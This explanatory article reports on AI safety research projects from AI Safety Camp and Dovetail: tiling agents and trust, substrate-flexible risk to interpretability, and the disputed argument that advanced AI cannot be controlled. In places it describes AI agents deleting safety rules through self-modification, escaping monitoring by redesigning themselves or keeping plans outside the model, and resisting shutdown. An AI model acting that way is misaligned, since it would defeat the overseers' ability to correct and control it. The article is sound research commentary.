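| Summer 2025 | ARIA | £36,000 a year, pro rata | 10 weeks, in some cases extended to a year | Anyone, but preferably in the UK |
| Spring 2026 | ARIA | £30 an hour | 10 weeks, ending by mid-August | UK residents only |

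Dovetail has no office. Altair lives near San Francisco and Harwood in Britain, and the first fellows included students at universities in São Paulo, London and Massachusetts. Members meet two to five times a week, far more often than a camp team, and talk on a chat server in between. Fellows in the first cohort also started their own unplanned reading groups, meeting on calls to read papers and textbooks. The cohort that finished in early 2026 gave its closing talks on Zoom, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* invited anyone to join. The residence rule for 2026 came from the funding and excluded students in São Paulo, even though they could have done the work from there.

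Cifuentes became a fellow in November 2025 and dated his paper 4 February 2026, so three months can be enough to prove a theorem. But he set out to remove two assumptions from a published proof, and in its 2025 advert Dovetail had already suggested adapting that result. The camp team had to start by formulating its question mathematically.

### Which of this needed the camp

Altair would probably have worked on the agent structure problem anyway. He had been around the AI safety community since about 2010, and Wentworth had already made the problem well known. The camp gave him six people to think with and some evidence that he could lead a group. It had no visible influence on DeepMind's theorem.

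Harwood had a doctorate in physics from University College London, on feedback in quantum mechanics. Dovetail dates his interest in agent foundations to the camp, and he wrote much the same on a forum profile soon afterwards, before there was a group to promote. He has stayed in the field for more than two years and is the named recipient of Dovetail's largest grant. Having a British co-lead may have helped with ARIA, a British funder, but ARIA's list of recipients also includes the American company Galois, so Altair might have won the money without him.

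The 2026 results depend on the camp in different ways. Cifuentes extended DeepMind's theorem, and relied on Dovetail for his salary and colleagues but not for the idea. Cross named two inspirations, the DeepMind paper and Altair's write-up of the camp project, which contains the suggestion about outgrowing lookup tables. Cross has since turned to a question closer to Gillen's, in a post called "When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?", and cautioned in a comment that the result doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. That would depend on which imperfect goals training tends to produce.

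## Trust, substrates and informal theory: the projects of 2025 and 2026

Abram Demski, who led a theory project at AISC10 a year after Altair's, was already a well-established researcher. In *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for applicants in late 2024, he wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling, the question of when an agent would keep its own principles if it could change them. Many of the ideas were unpublished, so newcomers couldn't read up on them. He wanted to prepare a few people to make progress on the problem. He had no funding for the project when he announced it.

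From January to April 2025, Demski taught Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport. AI Safety Camp reported that he lectured almost every week and met each student individually. He posted the video link in *Lecture Series on Tiling Agents #2* so outsiders could listen, and a few did. His project resembled a small university seminar, and he acted as a mentor, though Linsefors had stressed that a camp lead didn't have to be one.

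### When an agent would leave itself alone

Suppose a hospital robot has a rule against opening the medicine cabinet and can edit its own program. If the rule gets in the way of its work, the robot has a reason to delete it. A safety property therefore offers little protection unless the agent would also want to keep it.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from the definition that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions, at least with respect to changes that would violate the property. The word comes from floor tiles, which repeat across space as the property should repeat over time.

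The definition covers more than self-modification. It describes the alignment problem when a person is deciding whether to trust an AI, and corrigibility when an AI is deciding whether to leave a person alone, including a person who has come to switch it off.

Failure to tile can also count against a theory of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. But if an agent following the theory hears about the predictor early enough, the theory also recommends that it rewrite itself to take only one, which means abandoning the theory.

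A reader of Demski's proposal asked whether it would be easier to study AI that can't fully rewrite itself. Demski replied that until people understand the algorithm that training produces, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. He also thought that developers who rely on an AI never getting the chance to remove its safeguards are "effectively in a fight with it".

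### Why an agent can't simply trust its own proofs

In early work on tiling, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that reason by formal proof. For example, an agent might act only if it can prove that the action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't foresee every action the successor will take, so it needs the general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. Since they share axioms, this amounts to "if I can prove P, then P" for every statement P.

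That sounds harmless, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes it fatal. The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself:

1. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P". Formal arithmetic allows sentences like this.
2. If the agent could prove S, it could check the proof, and so also prove that S is provable. Together these would give it a proof of P. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it knows that if S is provable, then P is provable.
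3. The agent trusts its own proofs, so it accepts that if P is provable, then P is true. Combined with step 2, this gives "if S is provable, then P". That is S, so the agent has now proved S.
4. Having proved S, the agent knows that S is provable. By S itself, it concludes P.

These steps work for any P, so an agent that trusts all its own proofs can prove that 0 = 1, or that a deadly action is safe. It could consistently trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

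Trusting without a reason doesn't work either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the paper version of Demski and Garrabrant's essays, describes the result as the procrastination paradox. An agent that must eventually press a button can trust every day that its future self will do it, and so never press it.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that such agents would trust themselves. Demski told a reader that he had lost interest in the logical approach. He thought weighing expected results was a better model of an agent than proving every action safe, though he still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for how agents cooperate.

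### What *Understanding Trust* proves and assumes

Demski and colleagues studied agents that use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

The standard example involves a perfect predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses, because paying is now a pure loss. Before the toss, though, being the sort of agent that pays was worth

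½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = $45,

so an ordinary agent would have wanted to change itself. An updateless agent pays without any modification.

The paper's first theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behavior. In a fair world, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could get the same results by pretending to solder and then behaving as if it had rewired itself. So rewiring is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

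A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, someone asks the agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self picks green with probability p, it expects $10p from green and $5(1 − p) from red, so it picks red whenever p is below one third. If both selves are this pessimistic, the agent gets $5 instead of $10, so it would gain by rewriting itself.

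Any theorem about this kind of agent has to exclude such traps. The second theorem excludes them by assuming, in effect, that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable".

The third theorem is the most interesting one. Suppose the robot can solder in a fixed response to one situation that it will face tomorrow. The proof compares its options:

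- By fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder today and then giving that response tomorrow anyway.
- This can't be worth more than the best possible combination of a choice today and a choice tomorrow.
- The robot knows that tomorrow's choice will follow the same rule as today's, and expects it to be at least as good as tomorrow's part of the best combination.
- So it can do at least as well today without soldering.

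The robot doesn't have to know what it will choose tomorrow, so this is closer to what people mean by trust. But the third step makes a strong assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also assume that each modification changes exactly one response and always works, and they rely on self-referential estimates without building a system that can make them. They call the results mathematical sketches, which seems fair.

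A real agent would also lack the time to work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Its first beliefs might be almost arbitrary, in which case it shouldn't honour commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues illustrate a possible solution with a biased coin. The predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and refuse to pay if heads has a probability above 10/11. If the payment depends on what the agent would do on average over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues hope an agent could treat the results of its own further thinking similarly, but they have only conjectures about how.

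### Who carried on, and the recordings

The paper is dated 11 March 2025, midway through the camp, but Demski had drafted it in 2024. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, he described the paper as both an input and an output of the project. Hsia and Rapoport helped enough with the revision to become co-authors, and Gabor and Malov gave comments. According to the paper, the approach behind the third theorem goes back to work that Linsefors did with Alex Mennen during an internship at MIRI.

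As the camp ended, Demski wrote in *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations* that most of the group planned to keep meeting every Thursday. AI Safety Camp later named Hsia and Malov as the two who still met with him regularly, so only one of the two student co-authors is known to have stayed. The meetings were continuing in January 2026, and anyone could ask to join.

The recordings were less successful. Demski had hoped to publish the lectures as an introduction to his research, but he disliked listening to himself and found even other people's edits hard to review. By January 2026, nine months after the camp, he had uploaded two with minimal edits by AI and promised more soon.

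Demski's first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. In the follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking, just as a robot might trip over its own power cable. Demski's mentor page at MATS, another AI safety programme, describes a further step, which is to work out when one idealised reasoner, standing for human scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another, standing for progress by AI.

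Demski would surely have continued this research without the camp, but the camp gave him two co-authors and a weekly audience. Four people also had a few months of regular contact with someone who knew the unpublished work.

### Formal definitions made to order

Demski gave the vague word "trust" an exact definition and then worried about its assumptions. Sahil Kulshrestha, who used to work at MIRI, doubts that exact definitions will work for many of the most important concepts. His group has called itself High Actuation Spaces, Live Theory, Autostructures and, most recently, Groundless. According to *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a series of posts by Matt Farr and others in the group, concepts like deception, harm and power are easy to point to but hard to define. The instances of each concept have a family resemblance but no single feature in common.

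A chatbot might deceive by saying something it believes is false, or by saying only true things but leaving out the one fact that matters. A trading program might deceive without saying anything, by placing orders it intends to cancel. A definition that mentions false statements covers only the first case, while one broad enough for all three might also count a surprise party as deception.

Autostructures proposes keeping the insight in informal language and having AI write a formal version for each situation. The group compares this to inviting people to a conference. An organiser can fill in names on a template, or tell a language model what the invitation should achieve and let it write to each guest separately. In the second case, the letters don't need to share any wording.

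The plan assumes a period in which AI is cheap, fast and able to turn a researcher's rough idea into mathematics, but still needs people to decide which ideas matter. This forecast already looks cautious about AI's mathematical ability.

Kulshrestha and Murray Buchanan led the project at AISC10, with twelve team members and two facilitators. The first phase focused on tools and design, and Groundless' *Research* lists about 20 people and eight prototype interfaces for it. In the second phase, four teams worked with causal loop diagrams, which show how quantities increase or decrease one another. One team tried to extract such structures from conversations, another to combine existing formal models, and a third to change a model in ways that depend on its context. The fourth designed an automatic wiki that would explain formal work differently to each reader.

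After the camp, three teams continued work on a platform for personal software, a tool called Live Discernment, and a tool for following the threads of a conversation. Aayush Kucheria, Kuil Schoneveld, Aditya Adiga and Jayson Amati built and presented the prototypes, and Schoneveld later led the Autostructures project at AISC11. Groundless lists demonstrations and talks, but no trial of whether researchers do better work with these tools. A good first trial would compare researchers using them with researchers using an ordinary chatbot.

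### AI 2037

Kulshrestha led a second project at AISC11, with Demski and someone listed as TJ as co-leads. It began from the familiar puzzle of why AI systems do very well at some tasks but fail at others that look no harder. AI Safety Camp announced it as an exploration of the claim that AI will struggle to have "cognitive, executional, and bodily integrity". Roughly, the claim is that an AI's beliefs, plans and parts may not hold together as a whole.

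The proposal's example is the persistence of hallucinations. An AI might write an excellent legal argument and support it with a case that doesn't exist. Kulshrestha's claim is that failures of this sort could continue even as AI becomes more intelligent, efficient and generally agentic. The year 2037 is a playful way of saying "for a while", not a forecast. If the claim is right, it would affect both how soon AI becomes dangerous and in what way. (It is a different claim from the argument that advanced AI can never be controlled, which another camp project took up.)

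In one of their recorded talks, Kulshrestha and Demski imagined phoning someone in a simulation to tell them they live in one. Kulshrestha argued that the person might understand every word and still carry on as before, because everything around them would keep pulling them back. In the same way, an AI might have a piece of information without making it part of how it acts. Demski was unconvinced, according to Groundless's summary of the talk.

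As it stands, the claim is hard to refute. If a new model makes fewer silly mistakes, a defender can say that it has become more intelligent but still lacks integrity, and the claim sets no date by which the struggle has to end. The organisers seem to have recognised this problem. Groundless (2025) asked participants to make specific conditional bets and forecasts, answer counter-arguments, and collect evidence for and against. For instance, a bet on how often an AI agent contradicts its own earlier decisions during a month-long task could be proved wrong.

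### When the machinery changes

Farr's project at AISC11 was about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the computations that produce it. Farr and colleagues think this research rests on two assumptions: that the structures it finds will stay much the same as AI becomes more capable, and that they will remain a reliable guide to what AI does.

The *MoSSAIC* post on substrates defines a substrate as the programmable environment in which a system runs. A cash register can do the same addition in decimal or binary, using gears or chips, but knowing how the gears work won't help anyone repair the chips. Substrate-flexible risk is the danger that an AI's substrate changes and safety tools designed for the old one stop working. The substrate can change even if the AI stays on the same machine. Its developers might adopt a new architecture, or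 give it tools and an external memory. A detector that checks for plans inside the model would then miss a plan kept in a file. More speculatively, a future AI might redesign itself, perhaps in ways that escape monitoring.

One of the group's examples is Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In 2024 researchers proved that Mamba's computation is equivalent to a hidden form of attention, the central mechanism in transformers. They still had to alter existing interpretability tools to make them work on Mamba. This supports Farr's point that methods don't transfer automatically, but also suggests that people can adapt them when the change is modest.

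In an older, stranger example from 1996, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a programmable chip that could tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the winning circuit would have looked useless on a circuit diagram because they weren't connected to the path from input to output, yet they were essential. They worked through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components.

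*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, independently supports doubts about the second bet. It notes that an explanation may identify one computation behind a behaviour and miss others, and that most methods for tracing circuits explain how a model produces a single token, or word fragment. Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to explain. But these problems with interpreting today's models would exist even if the architecture never changed, so they don't show that changing substrates will be a major source of danger.

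Farr has traced the work to a High Actuation Spaces project at the 2024 camp and to MATS that summer. In *Retroactive funding for developing new substrate-flexible risk threat model*, a request on the charity funding site Manifund, he estimated that he had worked on it one or two days a week for a year, mostly at his own expense. An earlier request, *MoSSAIC*, had raised nothing. The Tokyo AI Safety Conference accepted the first version, written with Chris Pang and Kulshrestha, as a poster in 2025. Adiga and Amati from the Autostructures team and Aditya Prasad, one of its facilitators, helped write a longer version. A second conference accepted that version, and BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, added it to its technical curriculum.

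### Can anyone check the results?

The projects differed in supervision and size as well as in method. The table leaves out team sizes for 2026 because the announcements don't give them.

| Project | Lead and supervision | Team | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Trust, 2025 | Demski, with weekly lectures and individual meetings | 4 students | A paper with proofs and explicit assumptions; lecture videos |
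| Autostructures, 2025 | Kulshrestha and Buchanan, with 2 facilitators | 12 members | Eight prototypes, demonstrations, three continuing teams |
| Substrate papers, 2025 | Farr, with help from Kulshrestha | 3 authors, then 5 | A poster and a mainly conceptual paper of about 12,700 words |
| Autostructures, 2026 | Schoneveld | – | Planned: interface designs |
| AI 2037, 2026 | Kulshrestha, with Demski and TJ | – | Planned: bets, forecasts and collected evidence |
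| Substrate project, 2026 | Farr | – | Planned: formal arguments and a route to experiments |

Readers can check Demski's proofs line by line and reject an assumption. Readers can try out a prototype if it is available, but this doesn't test the theory that inspired it.

Groundless works less formally because, Farr and colleagues argue, current safety research has either too much context or too little. Interpretability results can depend on too much context, so they may hold only for one architecture. Agent foundations includes too little, and its abstractions leave out details that decide what happens in practice. For instance, the usual mathematical measure of an algorithm's speed doesn't account for the graphics chips that made modern AI practical. Engineers had to rewrite algorithms for those chips by hand, and the group hopes that AI can now adapt theories in a similar way.

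It also has a precedent in economics. Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning proposed that the immediate cause of inflation is conflict over relative prices, and worked the idea out in several models. This is a good argument for letting one insight have many formal versions, but a weaker one for having AI write them, since the two economists built their own models and other economists can check each one.

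The main objection is that such claims are hard to test. Suppose an AI turns an informal account of deception into a definition for a trading program, and the definition misses an obvious fraud. The account may be wrong, or the AI may have translated it badly. Unless someone says in advance how to tell which, defenders of the account can blame any failure on the translation. Farr came close to conceding this about the substrate work when he called its arguments "mostly conceptual" and asked for money to make them more rigorous.

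Demski's position is somewhere in between. According to MATS's account of his research, a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and researchers have to keep track of their assumptions. Yet he also thinks that intelligent agents can defeat patterns that otherwise look robust, which is very close to Farr's worry. His own theorems are a long way from any real AI. He and his co-authors write that even the improved results they hope for would still be "woefully unrealistic", but anyone can see which assumptions make them so.

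The 2026 projects could have answered part of the objection by publishing the bets or the plan for experiments. In April 2026, as AISC11 was ending, Groundless's research list included nothing from its three projects at the camp, though results may have appeared since.

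## The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled: a disputed project

Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's founders and organisers, has spent years explaining a theory that many AI safety researchers reject. According to the theory, an AI that could sustain itself without people would eventually make the Earth unlivable for them, however good its original goals were. The theory comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist whom Ellen calls his mentor. Landry posted several explanations around the time of AISC7, the small invitation-only camp of October 2022. A team at AISC8 tried to make the argument clear to other researchers, and a team at AISC10 tried to express it mathematically.

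The AISC8 project led to Ellen's account, *The Control Problem* (2023), and to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* (2023), in which Roman Yen summarised a dialogue by Landry for general readers. The clearest version of the argument is Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which sets it out in nine numbered steps without endorsing it. Petillo later led a project on language models at AISC10.

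### What the argument says

Ellen uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in an unusual sense, to mean machinery that learns and can also run the mines, chemical plants and factories it needs to replace its own parts. A fully automated economy would count even if no single program ran it, but a chatbot would not. Controlling something means steering it into a chosen set of states, which requires a repeating loop of detecting what is happening, modeling it, simulating what will follow, comparing that with the goal, and correcting.

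*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, describes a gradual change under evolutionary pressure towards expansion. "Substrate" here means the physical material of a system, not the programmable environment Farr had in mind. The process doesn't require the AI to plan anything. Suppose an AI runs a thousand repair robots, and a copying error makes one of them order slightly more spare parts than it needs. That robot lasts longer than the others. If the AI models new robots on the ones with the best service records, the error spreads.

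The table condenses Petillo's steps and separates claims about the physical world from those that Landry and Ellen present as matters of logic.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Self-sufficient machinery has to keep changing, because it learns and its parts wear out | Empirical |
| It can't foresee all the effects of those changes | Partly empirical, partly claimed as logical |
| Some changes help a component to last or multiply, and these become more common | Empirical at first; the rest follows from natural selection |
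| The conditions that machines need are deadly to humans, and machines would win any competition | Empirical |
| Stopping this process takes more control than any system can have | Claimed as logical |

### Conditions that suit machines

Making computer chips requires extreme heat, while people need surroundings close to room temperature. According to Yen, reactions between carbon compounds mostly happen between −100 and 500°C, and those involving silica between 500 and 3,000°C. Machines would also last longer without the oxygen that people breathe, because it causes rust.

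These differences are real but prove little, since people live safely a few streets away from foundries that are deadly inside. In the comments on *The Control Problem*, a reader named Mitchell pointed out that machines could use the rest of the solar system or form a partnership with living things. Ellen replied that a population of components can't simply decide to leave, any more than an invasive species in Australia can, and that those that stayed would multiply on Earth.

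Yen concluded that humans would need a barrier between themselves and the machines. Only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it, and it must never leak, because a single hole might let in something that multiplies. Yen thought the machines would have no reason to maintain it, since they would not need the labour, intelligence or reproduction that humans can offer in exchange.

Linda Linsefors, the camp's other long-standing organiser, thought this just restated the usual alignment problem. An AI won't care about people unless someone programs it to, and alignment researchers want to build one that would maintain the barrier without payment. Landry answered that alignment ultimately depends on having a similar metabolism, or way of getting and using energy, so beings with very different metabolisms must drift out of alignment. That is a new premise, and at least as doubtful as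 the one it was meant to defend. But Linsefors's objection leaves open whether an AI that did care about people could keep caring about them.

### Restraint, and how long it has to last

Mitchell's best counterexample was the treatment of cows in India. Most Hindus have long refused to eat them despite the obvious incentive, and Mitchell suggested that an AI civilisation might have a similar taboo against harming the biosphere. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cows and humans need nearly the same conditions, and that restraint among machines would have to be virtually universal, because one group without it could keep expanding until everyone was dead.

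This last reply is the strongest, but it assumes that the restrained majority couldn't stop the exceptions. Another critic argued that designers could arrange incentives so that harmless AI systems do better than harmful ones, in which case selection would work in people's favour. Ellen's answer to such proposals is that no designer could foresee all the ways components might affect their own survival.

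Landry estimated that the process would take less than 500 years. Ellen argued that it would be much faster than ordinary evolution because factories could produce new hardware in days to months, software is easy to copy, and selection could reuse functions that engineers had already built. These reasons don't amount to a calculation, so the 500-year figure is little more than a guess.

One of Petillo's readers suspected that the argument worked only over infinite time, when everything possible eventually happens. Petillo denied that it assumes infinite time. Still, a later forum post, *Designing for Perpetual Control*, makes the related point that the longer a machine must be kept safe, the more the task looks like "perpetual control".

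Some simple arithmetic shows what defenders of the argument would have to prove. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1 per cent in every century, the chance of avoiding one for n centuries is 0.99ⁿ. That is 95 per cent after five centuries, and it falls towards zero as n grows. But if the risk halves each century, the total chance of failure can never exceed

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

A risk that never quite disappears doesn't make disaster certain. The argument needs a reason why a very capable AI couldn't keep reducing that risk.

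### Why control is supposed to fail

Ellen and Petillo's readers largely agreed that this was the crux. Ellen argues from what he calls a "fundamental inequality", in which selection can act on any physical effect that helps a component survive, but a control system can act only on effects it can detect, model and correct. Tracking the side effects of one circuit takes many other circuits, which have side effects of their own. A more intelligent system needs more components, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. For example, 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 form almost two million.

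Correction can also select for faults that are hard to detect. If an inspector removes every component that looks faulty, the remaining faults are hidden.

It is hard to dispute that control is always incomplete, but the argument depends on the much stronger claim that it is insufficient. A thermostat can't track a single molecule in a room, yet it keeps the room at the right temperature because the molecules' movements average out. Petillo recognised this and contrasted gases with three bodies orbiting one another, where a tiny error in the starting positions grows until the forecast is useless. The question is which of the two a world run by AI would resemble in the respects that keep people alive, and counting possible effects can't answer it.

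Readers raised several objections to this step. One reader argued that an AI with good values and no rivals would notice the danger and design a successor with almost perfect error correction. Error correction can be very powerful. If a computer stores three copies of a bit, each with a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and uses the majority value, the result is wrong about three times in a million. Ellen replied that this works for bits because it is clear what counts as an error. In a neural network or an automated economy, somebody first has to define the errors, and the system keeps changing. This is a good reply to a claim of perfection, but it doesn't show that imperfect correction would fail.

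Other critics pointed out that engineers run very complicated systems safely. Failures in a chip factory, for example, don't build up until everyone inside is dead, because people notice and fix them. Ellen answered that factories also depend on workers, who would refuse to work there if too many died, and that machinery that didn't need workers would lack this safeguard. This is probably his most persuasive reply, since it identifies a real difference between present technology and a self-sufficient AI. In the discussion of Petillo's post, a defender gave a weaker example, the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight after two earlier disasters had led to tighter controls. That shows that controls can miss something, but not that errors must accumulate.

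Another of Petillo's readers compared an aligned AI to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf and would rather die than kill his neighbours. If the theory is true, an AI that cared about people could work that out and switch itself off. A defender objected that this assumed the AI would be aligned and stay aligned. But the theory is supposed to hold whatever values the AI starts with, so it has to cover an AI that starts with good values and understands the theory. Even so, this is hardly an argument for building such an AI, since it would have to destroy itself to keep people safe.

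### Is it a proof?

Mitchell concluded that the argument might show control to be impractical, but not logically impossible, because whether a mind can manage its own evolution seemed to depend on the mind and its world, and it would surely be possible in simple imaginary worlds. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is true, but he had also written that AGI would "necessarily" cause human extinction. Another reader of their exchange thought the argument's crucial step was "more asserted than proven".

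Ellen often puts the burden of proof on the other side, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who pointed out that nobody has rigorously shown the control problem to be solvable. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a solution for granted, but it isn't evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Ellen himself accepts that control could turn out like flight, which also once seemed impossible.

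Established theorems support the argument less than they seem to. Yen appealed to Rice's theorem, which says roughly that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. People can still check particular programs, and engineers can use only those they know how to check. Yen replied that a self-modifying AGI wouldn't stay within those limits.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a related argument more formally. It concludes that any supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would therefore need a supervisor that nobody could certify either. But the paper also describes restrictions that avoid this difficulty by limiting what an AI can do, such as letting it plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Even a complete proof of this kind wouldn't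 establish that AI drifts towards killing people, because a system that nobody can certify might still behave well.

### The toy model at AISC10

In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), the proposal for AISC10, Ellen acknowledged that nobody had yet put the argument into a mathematical theorem. Landry had worked it out in his own analytical language and in computer programs, which other researchers couldn't easily check. Over five conversations with Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, Landry had reduced part of it to a simpler model, which took eight hours to explain.

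A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing a single 0 or 1 alters the output unpredictably. "Hashiness" is how much a function scrambles its input in this way. In Sandberg's outline, functions of 0s and 1s stand for the AI and the system meant to keep it aligned. The aim was to find out when that system can still make the AI produce a desired output.

Mixing could matter because it can force a controller to guess. Suppose a machine has 40 switches and 40 lamps and is safe only when every lamp is off. If each switch works one lamp, a controller needs at most 40 flips. If the machine scrambles the switches completely, each guess has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, so the controller needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. But if half of all lamp patterns were safe, it would need only about two attempts on average, however scrambled the machine was. The difficulty of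 control therefore depends both on how thoroughly the AI mixes information and on how rare safe outcomes are. Neither is known for any real AI, and engineers might build systems that mix less.

The proposal promised at least one draft paper by April 2025, with a mathematical version of the model and any proof the team had found. Participants Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu joined Ellen, Landry and Sandberg. The camp's summary afterwards called the project "a first, exploratory step" and left open whether the resources needed for control would grow steadily, exponentially or in sudden jumps. The team seems to have published no theorem or growth rate from the model.

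Even if it had succeeded, the model would have covered only half the argument, the limits of control. Ellen left for later work the claim that AI would converge on human extinction. One critic who had read an earlier research plan expected the collaboration to prove something correct but only slightly relevant to AI, because the assumptions would be too strong, and nothing published so far contradicts this.

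### The dispute over its place in the camp

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a charitable funder of AI safety work, gave the AISC7 project two grants of $170,000 and $135,000, presumably the two SFF grants mentioned in the AISC10 proposal. Together they make up more than a fifth of the roughly $1.4 million the camp lists as later funding for its projects. SFF evidently thought the question worth pursuing, but its funding doesn't establish that the project's answer is right.

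In January 2024, when the camp was appealing for money, a critic asked why Ellen kept posting work that other readers had dismissed as crankery. This worried the critic because many camp projects are conceptual, so organisers can't rely on experiments to identify promising directions. After reading about 50 pages of Landry's articles, the critic found them reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. Ellen replied that he had never claimed a mathematical proof, and asked why Sandberg would work with a crank. Sandberg's involvement is a reason to look at the argument, but he could find it interesting without believing it.

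Ellen's way of defending the theory hasn't helped. In his proposal, he asked applicants to "hold back on trying to find flaws" until they understood the model. In the discussion of Petillo's post, he wrote that people usually needed to spend at least a fifth as much time understanding the argument as he spent explaining it. His impatience is understandable after dozens of conversations in which people attacked something he hadn't said. But asking for so much time before criticism will mostly attract people who already find the theory promising.

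Linsefors answered that the camp didn't depend on Ellen being right. She thought alignment was probably possible, and the two organisers chose projects independently. Most of the 2024 projects were in her part of the programme. She had also criticised *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, an earlier summary of impossibility arguments by Ellen and others, and expected it to make readers less interested in Yampolskiy's work. A participant from 2022 added that Ellen had been posting "cranky technical stuff" during that edition too, and that the camp had still been fantastic.

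In its appeal for the 2026 edition, the camp told donors that it was unusually willing to support unconventional approaches, one of which might prove unexpectedly valuable. That is a reasonable policy for a programme with 31 projects, and this project had only two outside participants at AISC10. Supporting it may still have weakened the camp's case for funding. An evaluator for the LTFF told Ellen that he wasn't very interested in the projects on uncontrollable AI, although he felt much the same about most of the others.

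The camp's openness to unpopular ideas would also be easier to defend if an outsider had proposed this one. Ellen led the AISC10 project while helping to run the camp, and the camp doesn't seem to have explained publicly who assessed his proposal.

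## Infra-Bayesianism: exercises, discussion events and an online course

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory in which beliefs are sets of probability distributions. Like Landry's argument about control, it takes hours to explain, but it consists of theorems that anyone who knows enough mathematics can check. Vanessa Kosoy, who had given feedback to the wireheading team, and Alexander Appel began publishing it as a series of forum posts in August 2020.

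LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, a list of posts on the subject up to April 2025, gives an estimated reading time for each. The eight posts from August 2020 total 224 minutes, including 147 minutes of proofs. Three more by Appel added another 157 minutes by April 2021. Almost anyone new to the mathematics would need longer than this to learn it. Kosoy and Appel have since added a note to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* saying that they no longer recommend the series as an introduction, partly because its notation is obsolete.

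The list has at least seven introductions to the theory by outsiders between January 2021 and September 2023. The first was by Adam Shimi from the goal-directedness team. In March 2022 Kosoy advertised a job helping to communicate the theory. A year later John Wentworth offered $500 to anyone who could explain it in the language of game theory.

### Worlds the learner never considered

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and gives each one a weight. Whenever something happens, it updates:

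new weight ∝ old weight · the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened.

A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever the evidence. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and starts with a positive probability, a condition called realizability. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces infra-Bayesianism as a response to cases where realizability fails. It has to fail for an embedded agent, which can't hold a complete model of the world it is part of. Kosoy has pointed out that an agent outside its world would have the same problem if that world contained other agents as complicated as itself.

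Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. In fact the device simply alternates between heads and tails. After 100 tosses, the evidence favours the first coin over the second by a factor of

(0.6 · 0.4)⁵⁰ / (0.9 · 0.1)⁵⁰ ≈ 2 · 10²¹.

The learner is now practically certain of something false. It will bet on heads every time and win half its bets, when it could have won them all.

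Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to leave some things unspecified. A common example is a long string of 0s and 1s in which every second digit is 0 and the rest come from something too complicated to model. A single probability distribution has to assign probabilities to every digit, but a set can leave the other digits unspecified by containing all the distributions that put 0s in the right places. If the set also contains every mixture of its members (and its boundary), mathematicians call it a credal set. According to the *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, the theory's own objects generalise credal sets just as credal sets generalise probability distributions.

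### Betting on the worst coin

The agent chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value. For a set C of distributions μ and a utility U, it picks the policy π that maximises

min E<sub>μ</sub>[U(π)], taken over all μ in C.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p between 0.4 and 0.7, and a correct bet pays 1. The agent can also take a sure 0.45.

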